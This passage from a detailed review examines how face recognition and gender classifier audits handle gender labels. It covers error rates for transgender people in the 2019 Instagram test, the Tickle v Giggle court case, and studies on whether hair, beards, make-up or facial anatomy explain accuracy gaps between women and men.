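They also tested two popular labelling tools on Balanced Faces in the Wild, a dataset with gender labels. A classifier trained on FairFace matched the gender label for 96.3% of faces. DeepFace, whose creators trained it on both FairFace and UTKFace, matched only 85.4%, and its accuracy varied far more between groups. The best of their own classifiers reached 97.8%. If an audit has equal numbers of women and men, and the labelling errors meet the independence assumption, a 6-point gap would appear as about 5.6 points with the FairFace classifier's labels and as 4.3 to 4.6 points with DeepFace's, depending on how DeepFace's mistakes divide between women and men.

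The independence assumption is doubtful here because the labelling tool and the audited system process the same picture. It is especially doubtful when an audit of face recognition uses the tools Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues propose, because those tools are built on face recognition networks.

"Accuracy" here also means agreement with the labels already in the test dataset. The gender labels in a second dataset, BUPT, came from the FairFace classifier, by majority vote over each person's pictures. A matrix correction can recover the gap that those reference labels would have given, but if the labels record perceived categories, the correction cannot turn them into gender identity.

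Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues also treat it as a fault when a tool labels two photographs of one person differently. That makes sense if the label records identity or sex and the photographs were taken within a short period, but viewers may well perceive the same person's gender differently after a haircut.

Audits of a dataset's make-up, like audits of a system's performance, need to allow for label errors. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, used a FairFace classifier to infer gender and estimated that 3% of its "man" labels and 5% of its "woman" labels were wrong. Before running statistical tests, they randomly swapped those shares of the labels and made a similar adjustment for skin type. They then ran 126 sets of tests on whether men and women had the same distribution of age or skin type. The adjustment changed 88 of the results, making 84 of them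 more tolerant of differences.

The 88 results were not necessarily wrong. Mislabelling has already shrunk any measured difference between men and women by about 8%, and random swaps shrink it by about another 8%, whereas a correction should enlarge it. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their method leans towards finding no difference, which they prefer to discouraging users with false alarms.

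Some auditors have labels for only part of the data. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated this with US census survey data by hiding group labels from methods meant to reduce bias. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The reruns also drew different samples, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Tomar used the true labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the experiment shows how missing labels affect the choice of method but not how they affect the measurement.

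Adjusting a system's outputs using group labels can reduce its bias even when some of the labels are wrong. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) identifies conditions under which this works.

### Renaming a column and replacing its values

Renaming a column from "gender" to "sex" without changing its values doesn't change any error rate in either kind of audit. The name can still affect how people explain a gap in those rates or act on it. An engineer may look for a cause in bone structure if the column is labeled "sex", or in hair and make-up if it is labeled "gender", but the column alone supports neither explanation.

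Error rates can change when the labels come from a different source, such as passports instead of viewers. In a recognition audit with groups of equal size and the same number of people mislabelled in each direction, the gap can move by at most p + q. If an auditor is confident that p + q is at most 6%, wrong labels cannot account for all of a 20-point gap, but they could create or reverse a 2-point gap. In an audit of a gender classifier, the useful figure is the difference between the share of women whom viewers read as men and the share of men whom viewers read as women.

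The same distinction applies to comparisons between studies. If one audit took its labels from passports and another took them from viewers, the results may not be comparable even though both audits call the label "gender". An audit that reports results by "sex" may still be directly comparable to one that reports them by "gender" if viewers labelled both datasets in the same way.

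## Error rates for people whose sex, identity and appearance do not line up

In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested commercial gender classifiers on transgender people, which Gender Shades had not done. They used photographs that people had posted on Instagram with a hashtag for their gender. On average, the classifiers' answers matched the hashtag for 98.3% of women, 97.6% of men, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men.

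### The Instagram test

The team first read the documentation of ten services. Eight returned a gender for a face, and all eight allowed only two values. Seven called these male and female, or M and F. Clarifai, a US start-up, returned "masculine" or "feminine" in a field named "gender appearance".

Some services also returned a confidence score, which never fell below 0.5 because it was for the more likely of two options. Clarifai gave one picture of a young woman next to a statue a score of 0.500002 for female. A developer who stored only the category could not have told this result from a confident one.

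Seven queer, trans or nonbinary contacts suggested gender terms. The team chose seven hashtags to find photographs (#man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender) and collected 350 pictures for each, 2,450 in total. Every picture had to show exactly one face, at least three quarters of it visible, without blur or heavy filters, which made the task easier than it would be on ordinary snapshots.

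Four of the services they tested had a gender classifier. The table gives the share of photographs under each hashtag that each service labelled with the matching gender.

| Service | #transman | #transwoman | #man | #woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61.7% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Clarifai | 76.0% | 77.4% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| IBM | 71.4% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Microsoft | 72.8% | 87.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
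| Average | 70.5% | 87.3% | 97.6% | 98.3% |

With 350 photographs, the margin of error on a rate near 70% is about 5 percentage points either way. The gap between #man and #transman is at least 22 points for every service, so chance can't explain it. The order of the services is less certain. The paper names Microsoft as the most accurate on trans men, but Clarifai has the higher rate in the paper's table. The difference between the two is small enough to be due to chance.

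These errors would barely change the overall error rate in an ordinary audit. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 men, 10 of them transgender, and the classifier has the average error rates above. It would misclassify about 24 of the other 990 men and 3 of the 10 trans men. The overall error rate would be 2.7%, compared with 2.4% without the trans men, and a reader could not tell from it that the rate for trans men was almost 30%.

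Scheuerman and colleagues report 0% accuracy for the 1,050 photographs tagged #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, a figure they derived from the services' design. A program that can only answer "male" or "female" cannot correctly classify someone who is neither, however good its training data. The figure doesn't apply to newer AI models that answer questions about a picture in free text, since those can output "nonbinary" or decline to answer.

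### Errors measured against identity

The services' answers agreed with identity much more often than with sex assigned at birth. Most people who use #transman were presumably assigned female at birth, and most who use #transwoman were presumably assigned male. If an auditor scored the same answers by birth sex, the services would be right for only about 30% of the trans men and 13% of the trans women. So the classifiers are not responding to a fixed trace of birth sex in the face.

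*From language to algorithm* (Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira, 2024) reports that gender recognition software identified patients as female in 58.6% of pictures taken before facial feminization surgery and 93.7% of those taken after it. The study counted every patient as a woman both before and after surgery, so the standard for a correct answer stayed the same. The measured error rate fell from 41.4% to 6.3% because the patients looked different.

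Scheuerman and colleagues consider it an error to call a trans man "female", even if most people who saw the picture would do the same, because they take each person's own account of their gender as the standard. A vendor could reply that its product only describes appearance. Clarifai could best defend itself this way because of the names it gave its field and values. For example, one #transman photograph showed someone with long wavy hair, winged eyeliner and red lipstick, and "feminine" would be a fair description of that presentation but not of his identity.

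The test can't show how often this defence would succeed, because nobody recorded how human viewers perceived the faces. If viewers would have misjudged the same 30% of trans men, the classifiers matched human perception, but if viewers would have misjudged only 10%, many of the errors came from the classifiers themselves. Nobody can check this now, because the team destroyed the pictures after the analysis to protect the people in them, which was reasonable given that many of the captions discussed distress about gender.

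Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the companies' training data contained few or no transgender people, or at least few who present unconventionally. This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to that data. A classifier trained on viewers' labels could produce the same pattern even if its data included many transgender people whom those viewers had misjudged.

### What a hashtag records

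Hashtags are self-reports, so they are better evidence of identity than an annotator's guess, but people write them for an audience, not for researchers. Many of the posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags. Scheuerman and colleagues point out that a trans man may well tag his picture #man, so they could not assume that everyone under #man and #woman was cisgender (not transgender). Some people under #transwoman may identify as trans women but not as women, and others may also be nonbinary. The researchers still counted #transwoman as "female" and #transman as "male", because a classifier with only two labels can't be scored any other way.

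If some trans men were in the #man group, they probably lowered its rate a little, so the true gap could be slightly wider than the table suggests. Selection may matter more. Tagging a selfie #transman tells strangers that the person is trans, and people early in a transition may do this more often than those who have lived as men for many years and rarely mention it. If so, 70.5% is too low for trans men in general. People may also post only the pictures in which they look most masculine, which would make the figure too high. The hashtags don't reveal which effect is larger.

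The rates are good evidence that these four classifiers failed much more often for people who described themselves as trans, and more often for trans men than for trans women. They are weaker evidence of how often a classifier would fail for a randomly chosen transgender person, and they apply to the products as they were in 2019.

### Tests on faces with self-identified gender

Recruiting people and asking them their gender avoids the problems with hashtags. *Face the Facts* (Owens, Freiburger and colleagues, 2024) combined seven collections of portraits from psychology research in which participants had stated their own gender and race. The combined set had 1,492 faces, 832 of women and 660 of men, all with neutral expressions. The study tested four gender classifiers on these portraits between December 2022 and May 2023. DeepFace matched the person's stated gender for 72.5% of faces, Face++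 for 93.2%, Kairos for 96.3% and Amazon's Rekognition for 98.4%.

DeepFace and Face++ misclassified women significantly more often than men. Kairos and Rekognition showed no significant difference overall. For all four programs, however, accuracy among women depended on race, and Black women had the highest error rate of any group. DeepFace correctly labelled only 20% of them. Kairos misclassified 16 of 180 Black women (8.9%) and 6 of 151 Black men (4.0%). The pattern Gender Shades found therefore also appears when people label themselves.

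Owens and colleagues also used face averaging to show the errors. They marked 106 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, warped the faces so that the points lined up, and averaged the pixels. For each program, they made separate composites of groups such as the Black women it had classified correctly and the Black women it had classified as men. With Kairos, the composite of the misclassified women looks darker-skinned. Such composites are useful for generating hypotheses, but a few faces can easily sway a composite of 16, and Owens and colleagues compared them by eye.

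The composites may be better suited to communication. In an online experiment with 223 Black participants, people rated Kairos's results about half a point more biased on a seven-point scale when they saw composites than when they saw the equivalent numbers. An earlier experiment with 228 people, most of them white, found no significant difference.

This test can't replace the one from 2019, because the seven collections offered only "woman" and "man" and did not record who was transgender. If 1% of the participants were transgender, the sample would include about 15 transgender people, with no way to identify them. Measuring how a system performs on people whose identity differs from their sex at birth requires a dataset with answers to both of the National Academies panel's questions.

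### How computer vision papers treat gender

Such data are lacking partly because most researchers who build gender classifiers haven't looked for them. In a 2018 study, Os Keyes reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition from a 22-year period. As Thieme and colleagues summarize it, the papers treated gender as binary 95% of the time and as unchangeable 72% of the time. The second assumption is more surprising, because labeling a single photograph doesn't require gender to be fixed for life, whereas a researcher can choose two values for practical reasons, such as the labels available.

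Thieme and colleagues examined 50 papers on face and gender recognition published between 2010 and 2020. Only seven (14%) considered transgender or nonbinary people. That share probably overstates how common the subject is in the field, because their search terms included "trans", "transgender" and "non-binary".

The seven papers mostly define being transgender by medical treatment. One describes a transgender person as someone who undergoes "gender transformation" through hormone therapy, which leaves out everyone who transitions without hormones. Several treat the way hormones change a face as a technical obstacle to face recognition and look for features that stay the same. One raises the possibility that someone might take hormones to fool a border control system. Thieme and colleagues object that this revives an old stereotype of trans people as deceivers, which killers of trans women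 have used as an excuse. They are right that the scenario is far-fetched. The technical question is still legitimate, since a traveller who has transitioned needs the passport gate to recognize her, but the papers could have framed it as a way to help such travellers.

Only one of the seven was an attempt to go beyond two categories. Its creators collected online pictures of nonbinary celebrities and trained a classifier with a third output. *Decoding faces* (Beretta, Voto and Rozera, 2024) appears to describe the same project and reports an accuracy of 91.97% for its best model. This result does not necessarily solve the problem of the 0% in the Instagram test, because only 36% of the celebrities called themselves nonbinary. The others used terms such as "genderqueer" or "agender".

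The larger problem, as with FACET's "non-binary" label, is that identity isn't visible in a face. A classifier trained this way learns how nonbinary celebrities tend to look in published photographs, so it will also misclassify men and women who look like them. Keyes concludes that a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent is a contradiction in terms. That conclusion is convincing for systems described as detecting identity but less so for those described as detecting only presentation, although people can object to those as well.

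Thieme and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to the field's standards of success. All 50 papers discuss performance and accuracy, and researchers often show progress by beating earlier scores on a shared dataset. The most common dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, appears in 14 of the papers. A team that added a third category or asked people for their gender could no longer compare its score with earlier ones. This seems a more likely explanation than hostility for the neglect in the other 43 papers.

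### How people experience a wrong label

Some of the Instagram captions suggest why a wrong label can hurt. One trans woman wrote that she had spent an hour getting ready, only for someone in a shop to call her "sir". Microsoft's, IBM's and Clarifai's classifiers also assigned her the wrong gender. She presumably never learned of this, so the example only suggests how a label could hurt someone who saw it.

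Foad Hamidi and colleagues asked trans and gender-nonconforming people about such systems in interviews published in 2018. According to Beretta and colleagues, most participants thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Some explained that people expect technology to be objective, so a machine's label would feel more final. Thieme and colleagues write that participants saw no benefit in the systems, but Scheuerman and colleagues write that some participants discussed how a correct label could be affirming.

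Beretta and colleagues ran an online survey in which a gender classifier was set up to misgender respondents. Many strongly agreed that misgendering by a machine is worse than misgendering by a person, but almost as many thought it was less bad or no different.

People who agreed that machine misgendering is worse than human misgendering also tended to agree that it is better, which casts doubt on the survey answers. Beretta and colleagues interpret this as consistency, but the two statements contradict each other, so some respondents probably misread the questions or ticked the same end of the scale throughout. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the survey is best read as a sign that opinions are divided. It doesn't refute the interviews, which included fewer people but let them explain their views.

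### What vendors changed

Several companies have since stopped offering gender labels. IBM abandoned its face recognition products in 2020, and Microsoft withdrew its gender attribute after an announcement in 2022. Owens and colleagues left out both companies' classifiers because neither was still publicly available. These were two of the four classifiers in the Instagram test, and nobody can now check whether they would have improved.

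Google removed gender labels from its Cloud Vision service in February 2020, according to Ferreira and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*. The company said that appearance alone does not reliably show gender. The service now tags people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman". The change was limited, because Google's face analysis already had no gender field in 2019. The gendered words came from a separate feature that tags whatever is in a picture, and which had tagged the trans man with eyeliner and lipstick as "lady".

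Amazon still returns "male" or "female". According to Ferreira and Valença, Amazon's documentation describes the prediction as based on physical facial characteristics and meant for aggregate statistics, not for categorizing anyone's gender identity. In effect, Amazon claims to output a perceived category. By that standard, its 61.7% result for trans men in 2019 can't be treated as a 38.3% error rate without knowing whether viewers perceived those men as male or female.

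The disclaimer is weak in practice because it is in the documentation, while the program returns a field named "gender" that developers may pass on to their own users without the explanation. Amazon's documentation itself mentions an Indian dating app that uses Rekognition to analyse individual profiles, which is quite different from compiling statistics.

Ferreira and Valença compared public documents about Rekognition, Face++ and Google's Vision AI with a list of 19 recommended practices. They found no published policy from any of the three companies on how its product should treat gender. All three met the criteria for data protection law and user consent. The researchers tested no images and failed a company on a criterion if they found no document about it, so the results show only what the companies disclose, not how their software behaves. The comparison also favours Google, which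 gets credit for not inferring gender even though the selection rules required tools that infer it.

### Tickle v Giggle

An Australian court case concerned Giggle, a women-only social app run by Sall Grover and her company. *Not a giggling matter*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that new users had to upload a selfie, and another company's software assessed whether the face was a woman's.

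Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman. After she had surgery, the state of Queensland issued her an updated birth certificate that records her as female. In early 2021 she uploaded a selfie to Giggle, and the software let her in. A person later reviewed the same photograph, and Giggle blocked her in September or early October. She asked unsuccessfully to return, and sued for gender identity discrimination.

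| Who decided | Evidence | Category applied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | The selfie | Perceived category | A woman |
| Giggle's reviewer | The same selfie | Sex, judged from appearance | Not a woman |
| Roxanne Tickle | Her own sense of her gender, and her birth certificate | Gender identity and recorded sex | A woman |
| The Full Federal Court | The Sex Discrimination Act and the facts of the exclusion | "Gender identity" as the Act defines it | A transgender woman, unlawfully excluded |

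Giggle's side wanted to use biological sex as the criterion. IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling* describes Grover's last appeal as a battle to protect "biological female" spaces. But the software and the reviewer, like the annotators of a face dataset, had only a picture as evidence of biology.

Face analysis was a poor tool for that purpose. At the average rates in the Instagram test, an app that admitted everyone classified as female would let in 87% of trans women, turn away 70% of trans men, and reject about 2% of the people who tagged themselves #woman. Face analysis would work better in an app meant for anyone who looks like a woman to strangers, but it might still wrongly reject some women more often than others, as Kairos's results for Black women suggest.

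In August 2024 a single judge found that Giggle had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by imposing a condition that disadvantaged transgender women, and awarded her $10,000. Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026 three judges dismissed Giggle's appeal and found two acts of direct discrimination. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), Giggle and Grover had excluded Tickle, and then refused to readmit her, because of her "gender-related appearance" in the selfie. The judges raised the award to $20,000. Part of the increase was for how Grover had treated Tickle during the case and in public, according to the advocacy group Equality Australia's *Giggle v Tickle* (2026).

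The finding depends on the Act's definition of gender identity, which includes both a person's gender-related identity and their gender-related characteristics, such as appearance. Those characteristics would ordinarily be called gender expression or perceived category. Because the definition includes both, the court could find that a decision based on a photograph discriminated on the ground of gender identity, without ruling on whether the reviewer or the software had classified the face correctly.

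Giggle had also argued that the app was a special measure to promote equality between women and men, which the Act allows. The judges held that such a measure is not a defence to a claim of gender identity discrimination. They added that nobody had argued for any of the Act's general exemptions, and that service providers can apply for an exemption. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid every women-only service. It also doesn't set rules for face analysis software. Legal opinion on the ruling is divided, and *Giggle v Tickle, the Federal Court Appeal* (Law and Religion Australia, 2026) calls it "two steps back".

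On 10 September 2026, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused Grover permission to appeal (Nieuwoudt, 2026, *High Court Rejects Sall Grover's Final Appeal In Giggle v Tickle*), so both findings of direct discrimination stand.

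## Whether accuracy gaps between women and men come from anatomy or styling

A column's name can lead engineers to blame anatomy or styling for an error-rate gap, which can affect the remedy they choose. A traveller can't change the shape of her jaw, so an anatomical cause calls for a better algorithm or a different match threshold. If the cause is hair that covers part of her face, she can tie it back for the photograph. Several research teams have tried to find out which explanation is right by comparing women and men whose pictures are alike in some respect or by editing the pictures.

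### Hair and beards in face recognition

NIST's 2019 audit found accuracy gaps between women and men but did not investigate their causes. Researchers working with Kevin Bowyer at the University of Notre Dame and Michael King at the Florida Institute of Technology have investigated them. They compare two sets of similarity scores. Genuine scores come from two pictures of the same person, and low ones lead to false negatives. Impostor scores come from pictures of two different people, and high ones lead to false positives. Women usually have lower genuine scores and higher impostor scores than men.

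Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, tested whether women's hair explained the accuracy gap between women and men. They ran three recognition systems on the mugshot-style pictures in MORPH and on web pictures of Asian celebrities, and used a segmentation program to mark which pixels showed the face. In MORPH, the face filled 25% to 45% of the picture for most women and 45% to 70% for most men. The researchers masked the outer area of every picture and paired each woman's picture with the man's picture whose visible face region overlapped hers most.

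In the paired MORPH pictures, women's false negative rate was about the same as men's or slightly lower. Among the Asian celebrities, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The women in those pictures wore much more make-up than the men, and also matching the two groups on make-up narrowed the gap further. Styling therefore probably causes much of the gap in false negatives. But the pairing also removed an anatomical difference, because women's faces are smaller on average and so fill fewer pixels.

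Women's false positive rate stayed higher than men's in MORPH, and Albiero and colleagues suspected that anatomy was the cause. When they grouped faces by similarity, the women's faces merged into clusters sooner than the men's, so images of two different women tend to be more alike than images of two different men. But some men have beards and others don't, which also makes men look less alike.

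Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues tested whether beards explain the accuracy gap between women and men in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023). Their software found facial hair in 70% of the MORPH dataset's pictures of white men and 90% of its pictures of Black men. Two different men got lower similarity scores if only one had a beard than if both or neither did. Scores were also lower if one man was bald and the other had hair. Variety in men's hair and beards therefore reduces their false positives.

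To remove this advantage, the researchers dropped every picture with a bald head or facial hair. They then matched each woman's picture with a man's picture in which hair covered nearly the same pixels. They did this for MORPH and for a Notre Dame collection of 575 white women and 687 white men. They tested ArcFace, an open-source program, and a second system trained on equal numbers of women and men. The table gives the difference between women's and men's average scores in standard deviations, a statistic called d′.

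| System and pictures | Impostor gap before | Impostor gap after | Genuine gap before | Genuine gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, MORPH, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| ArcFace, MORPH, Black | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| ArcFace, Notre Dame, white | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |
| Balanced training, MORPH, white | 0.287 | 0.113 | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Balanced training, MORPH, Black | 0.410 | 0.085 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
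| Balanced training, Notre Dame, white | 0.204 | 0.023 | 0.261 | 0.091 |

The gap in genuine scores almost disappeared in most rows. The gap in impostor scores fell by 24% to 89%, depending on the system and the pictures.

A small gap in average scores can still matter, because false positives come from the extreme end of the impostor scores. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, and the operator sets a threshold at which 1 in 10,000 comparisons of different men gives a false positive, lowering d′ from 0.509 to 0.129 would reduce the rate for women from about 6.6 to 1.7 false positives per 10,000. For white women compared with white men in MORPH, using ArcFace, the rate would fall only from about 2.6 to 2.0. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, so these numbers are only illustrations.

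The balanced sets are also small, with only 684 of MORPH's 35,276 pictures of white men remaining. Bhatta and colleagues warn that some results for genuine scores may be unreliable because so few pairs were left. To test whether the gaps arose by chance, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and report that the balanced gaps lay more than one standard deviation from the random average. This is a weak test, since about one random draw in six would fall that far below the average. The impostor results for Black people are still convincing, at 18 or more standard deviations below the average, but the ArcFace result for white people in MORPH is only 1.7 below.

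The term "sex/gender", which Springer and colleagues use for differences with mixed causes, is a better name for what the researchers balanced than "sex" or "gender" alone. Whether a man can grow a beard depends largely on hormones, but he may shave it off because of fashion, work or religion. Baldness can likewise be inherited or result from shaving.

Bhatta and colleagues suggest asking people to pull their hair back when photographs are taken under controlled conditions, and building algorithms that account for hairstyle. Tying hair back could reduce false negatives, though most of the effort would fall to women. It would do little about the false positives that men avoid because their beards differ from one another.

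### What is left for morphology

The part of the impostor gap that remains after balancing could be anatomical, but simple measurements of the face don't explain it. Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, measured faces in 1,618 pictures with matching 3D scans. Men's faces were longer than women's, at 122.3 mm from the bridge of the nose to the chin against 111.6 mm, and they varied more in length. To test whether this variation makes men easier to tell apart, they removed the men with the longest and shortest faces until the variation was nearly equal, which had no noticeable effect on the gap. Matching women and men on the ratio of face width to height didn't reduce the gap either, and wide faces scored much like narrow ones.

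These tests are evidence against face size as the cause, but not against anatomy in general, because a recognition system can use the shape of the nose, the brow and many other details that three measurements don't capture.

Unequal training data doesn't explain the gap well either. Pangelinan and colleagues describe experiments in which the share of women in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. Equal shares did not produce equal accuracy. Training on 75% women gave the smallest gap, but other mixes gave higher accuracy. Choosing a mix only to close the gap could therefore leave women with worse results than they would get from a different mix.

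Styling seems to affect more recent systems less. *CounterFace* (2024) tested systems on edited synthetic faces. Most of the commercial and newer open-source systems could still match a person after an edit added heavy make-up or red lipstick or changed the hairstyle, but they were less reliable when the edit gave a woman facial hair. This suggests that hair and make-up cause fewer false negatives today than in the Notre Dame experiments. It is little evidence about false positives, which involve two different people. Nobody seems to have repeated the hairstyle balancing on systems released in 2025 or 2026, so anatomy's share of the current gap is unknown.

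Changing the algorithm may not be enough where a person makes the final decision. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), participants sometimes rejected a genuine picture of a suspect because the hairstyle had changed. The researchers noticed this during the experiment but had not set out to test it, so it needs further study before it can be treated as a finding.

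### Why gender classifiers misclassify Black women

Gender classifiers often fail most for Black women, and researchers disagree about why. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Anoop Krishnan, Ali Almadan and Ajita Rattani suggest facial morphology as a cause. They trained five neural networks on FairFace and tested them on 10,954 other FairFace pictures. On average, the networks correctly classified 74.9% of Black women, 87.9% of Black men and at least 83% of women in every other racial group. One network did badly on women of all races, which lowered these averages. The other four correctly classified about 83% of Black women and 92% of white women.

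To look for a cause, Krishnan and colleagues located 68 points on each of 1,000 faces per racial group, half of them women's, and had a program sort the faces into two clusters. One cluster contained 92% of the Black faces. When the program sorted only the Black faces, it did not separate women and men well, putting 88% of the women and 65% of the men in the same cluster. The researchers infer that Black women and men have similar facial structure, which could make the women hard to classify.

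The clusters are weak evidence that Black women and men are unusually alike, because the paper doesn't compare women and men this way in any other racial group. The position of a point in a snapshot also depends on head pose and expression. A better test would check whether the misclassified women were those whose measurements resembled men's.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) examined skin tone, hair and facial features in turn. They collected 1,204 pictures of members of parliament to approximate the benchmark used in Gender Shades. IBM's classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

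They first lightened the skin in pictures of 212 darker-skinned women and tried to leave everything else unchanged. With the simpler of two methods, the classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.1 for 86.6% of the women. The researchers conclude that skin tone has a minimal effect, which is fair for the average woman. But the classifier had misclassified only 33 of the women, and lightening corrected the output for five of them with one method and nine with the other. Skin tone could therefore explain up to about a quarter of the errors, unless lightening also made a similar number of correct outputs wrong.

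Hair length looked like a more promising explanation, because 29 of those 33 women had short hair. Accuracy for darker-skinned women was 75% with short hair and 92% with long hair. For lighter-skinned women it was 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women (72%) than the lighter-skinned women (46%). These figures imply an overall accuracy gap of about 15 percentage points between the two groups. If the darker-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the lighter-skinned women, the gap would still have been about 11 points, so the difference in hair length accounts for less than a third of the gap.

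The gap also persisted in new classifiers that received only the face, with the hair cropped out. One correctly classified 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. A classifier can evidently produce the gap without using hair, but IBM's classifier may still have used hair in pictures that included it.

Muthukumar and colleagues trained another classifier on CelebA and searched each picture for the smallest set of features that was enough to get the same label as the whole picture. For "female", these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and the lips were often pink or red. For "male", they were the nose and forehead. The researchers offer a styling explanation, that the celebrities in the training data wear a lot of make-up, and an anatomical one, that the shape of lips and cheekbones differs on average between women of African and European descent. Their method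 can't distinguish lipstick from lip shape. Photographing the same women with and without make-up would be a much more direct test.

Other studies find that appearance affects gender classifiers but don't settle which parts of it matter. Albiero and colleagues describe an experiment in which Guha Balakrishnan's team edited faces and found that hair length, facial hair and age affected the classifiers but skin colour did not. In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), some classifiers' accuracy for women depended on whether the face counted as attractive, while accuracy for men hardly changed. Attractiveness depends on both bone structure and make-up. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that hair is missing from some maps of the regions a classifier relies on, although other work finds hair crucial.

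There is fairly good evidence that skin tone is not the main cause. It is unclear whether facial structure or make-up matters more, and both probably contribute. If a classifier has learned to associate lipstick with women, adding more Black celebrities to its training data may not help a Black woman who wears none. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore recommend training data that varies in profession, cultural norms and economic status as well as ethnicity.

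### Cues outside the face

A classifier can also pick up cues from the photograph rather than the person. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, removed most of each picture and trained models to predict the male/female label from what was left. The pictures came from Open Images and COCO, two large collections of everyday scenes. They report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random picture labelled female as more "female" than a random picture labelled male. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

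| What the model received (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The person's outline, filled in white | 74.8% |
| The background, with a box covering the person | 70.8% |
| Only the box, which shows the person's size and position | 58.0% |
| Only the average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Skateboards and ties were associated with the label "male", and handbags and hair driers with "female". The link between colour and label probably arises because many pictures of people labelled male show grassy sports fields, while pictures of people labelled female are more often close-ups. The association with grass comes from what photographers chose to shoot and what the dataset's creators collected, not from anatomy or styling.

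A tight crop of the face removes most of these cues, so the figures don't carry over directly to CelebA or UTKFace. They also don't show that any product uses the cues. But they do show that "gender" is hard to delete from a picture. When Meister and colleagues ran a program designed to do so, 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background and the rest were in the person.

### Editing a person's sex in a photograph

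With a good image editor, a researcher can change some cues and leave the others alone. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) built such a test from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), using an editing program to turn pictures of women into pictures of men and the reverse. They call the edited attribute "sex" because they mean visible biological traits.

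Five annotators judged the edits against nine anatomical cues (facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin shape, brow ridge, cheekbones, lip fullness and hairline) and make-up. Make-up is not a sex characteristic, but most of the feminine-looking people in the original pictures wore it, and the program tended to remove it when making a face masculine. Jung and colleagues kept the pairs that at least three annotators accepted, which left 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs.

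Including make-up was practical, but it makes the pairs less useful for separating the effects of anatomy and styling. If one edit removes a woman's lipstick and gives her a heavier jaw, either change could explain a change in a classifier's output. The low share of accepted pairs also suggests that the program often failed to change sex-related cues cleanly.

The classifiers in this study don't output a gender. The CelebA classifier decides whether a person has blond hair, and the LFW classifier decides whether a person is smiling. Ideally, the person's sex should make no difference to either answer. The study measures this in two ways:

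- *Counterfactual fairness* requires the same output for the original picture and the edited one. Counterfactual disparity is the percentage of pairs with different outputs.
- *Group fairness* here requires that women and men with the same correct answer get each output equally often. Group disparity is the largest difference between them, in percentage points. If the classifier recognized 90% of blond women and 43% of blond men, for example, the disparity would be at least 47.

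Counterfactual pairing trains a classifier to process the original and edited pictures alike. On CelebA, it cut counterfactual disparity from 10.26 to 2.53, or from about 24 of the 230 pairs to about 6, but group disparity rose from 47.10 to 51.01. On LFW, counterfactual disparity also fell, from 18.06 to 9.20, while group disparity rose from 7.66 to 8.74.

Jung and colleagues explain this with a theorem about attributes, such as hair length, that are correlated with sex but not caused by it. Removing a beard from a picture doesn't lengthen the hair, so a classifier can give the same output for both versions and still depend on hair length. By the theorem, if a classifier has no counterfactual disparity, the gap between women and men with the same correct answer can't exceed the largest change in output that hair length can produce, averaged over the different ways the correct answer can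 look in a picture.

Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of blond people with long hair and 50% of those with short hair, whatever their jaws and beards look like. Its counterfactual disparity is zero. If 80% of the blond women and 10% of the blond men have long hair, it recognizes 82% of the women and 54% of the men, a gap of 28 points, which is within the theorem's limit of 40. If hair length had no effect on the output, the limit and the gap would both be zero.

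To test the explanation, the researchers edited hair length in CelebA pictures and counted how many outputs changed.

| Training method (CelebA) | Accuracy | Counterfactual disparity | Group disparity | Outputs changed by hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.53% | 10.26 | 47.10 | 15.27% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53 | 51.01 | 20.37% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08% | 4.44 | 13.23 | 10.85% |

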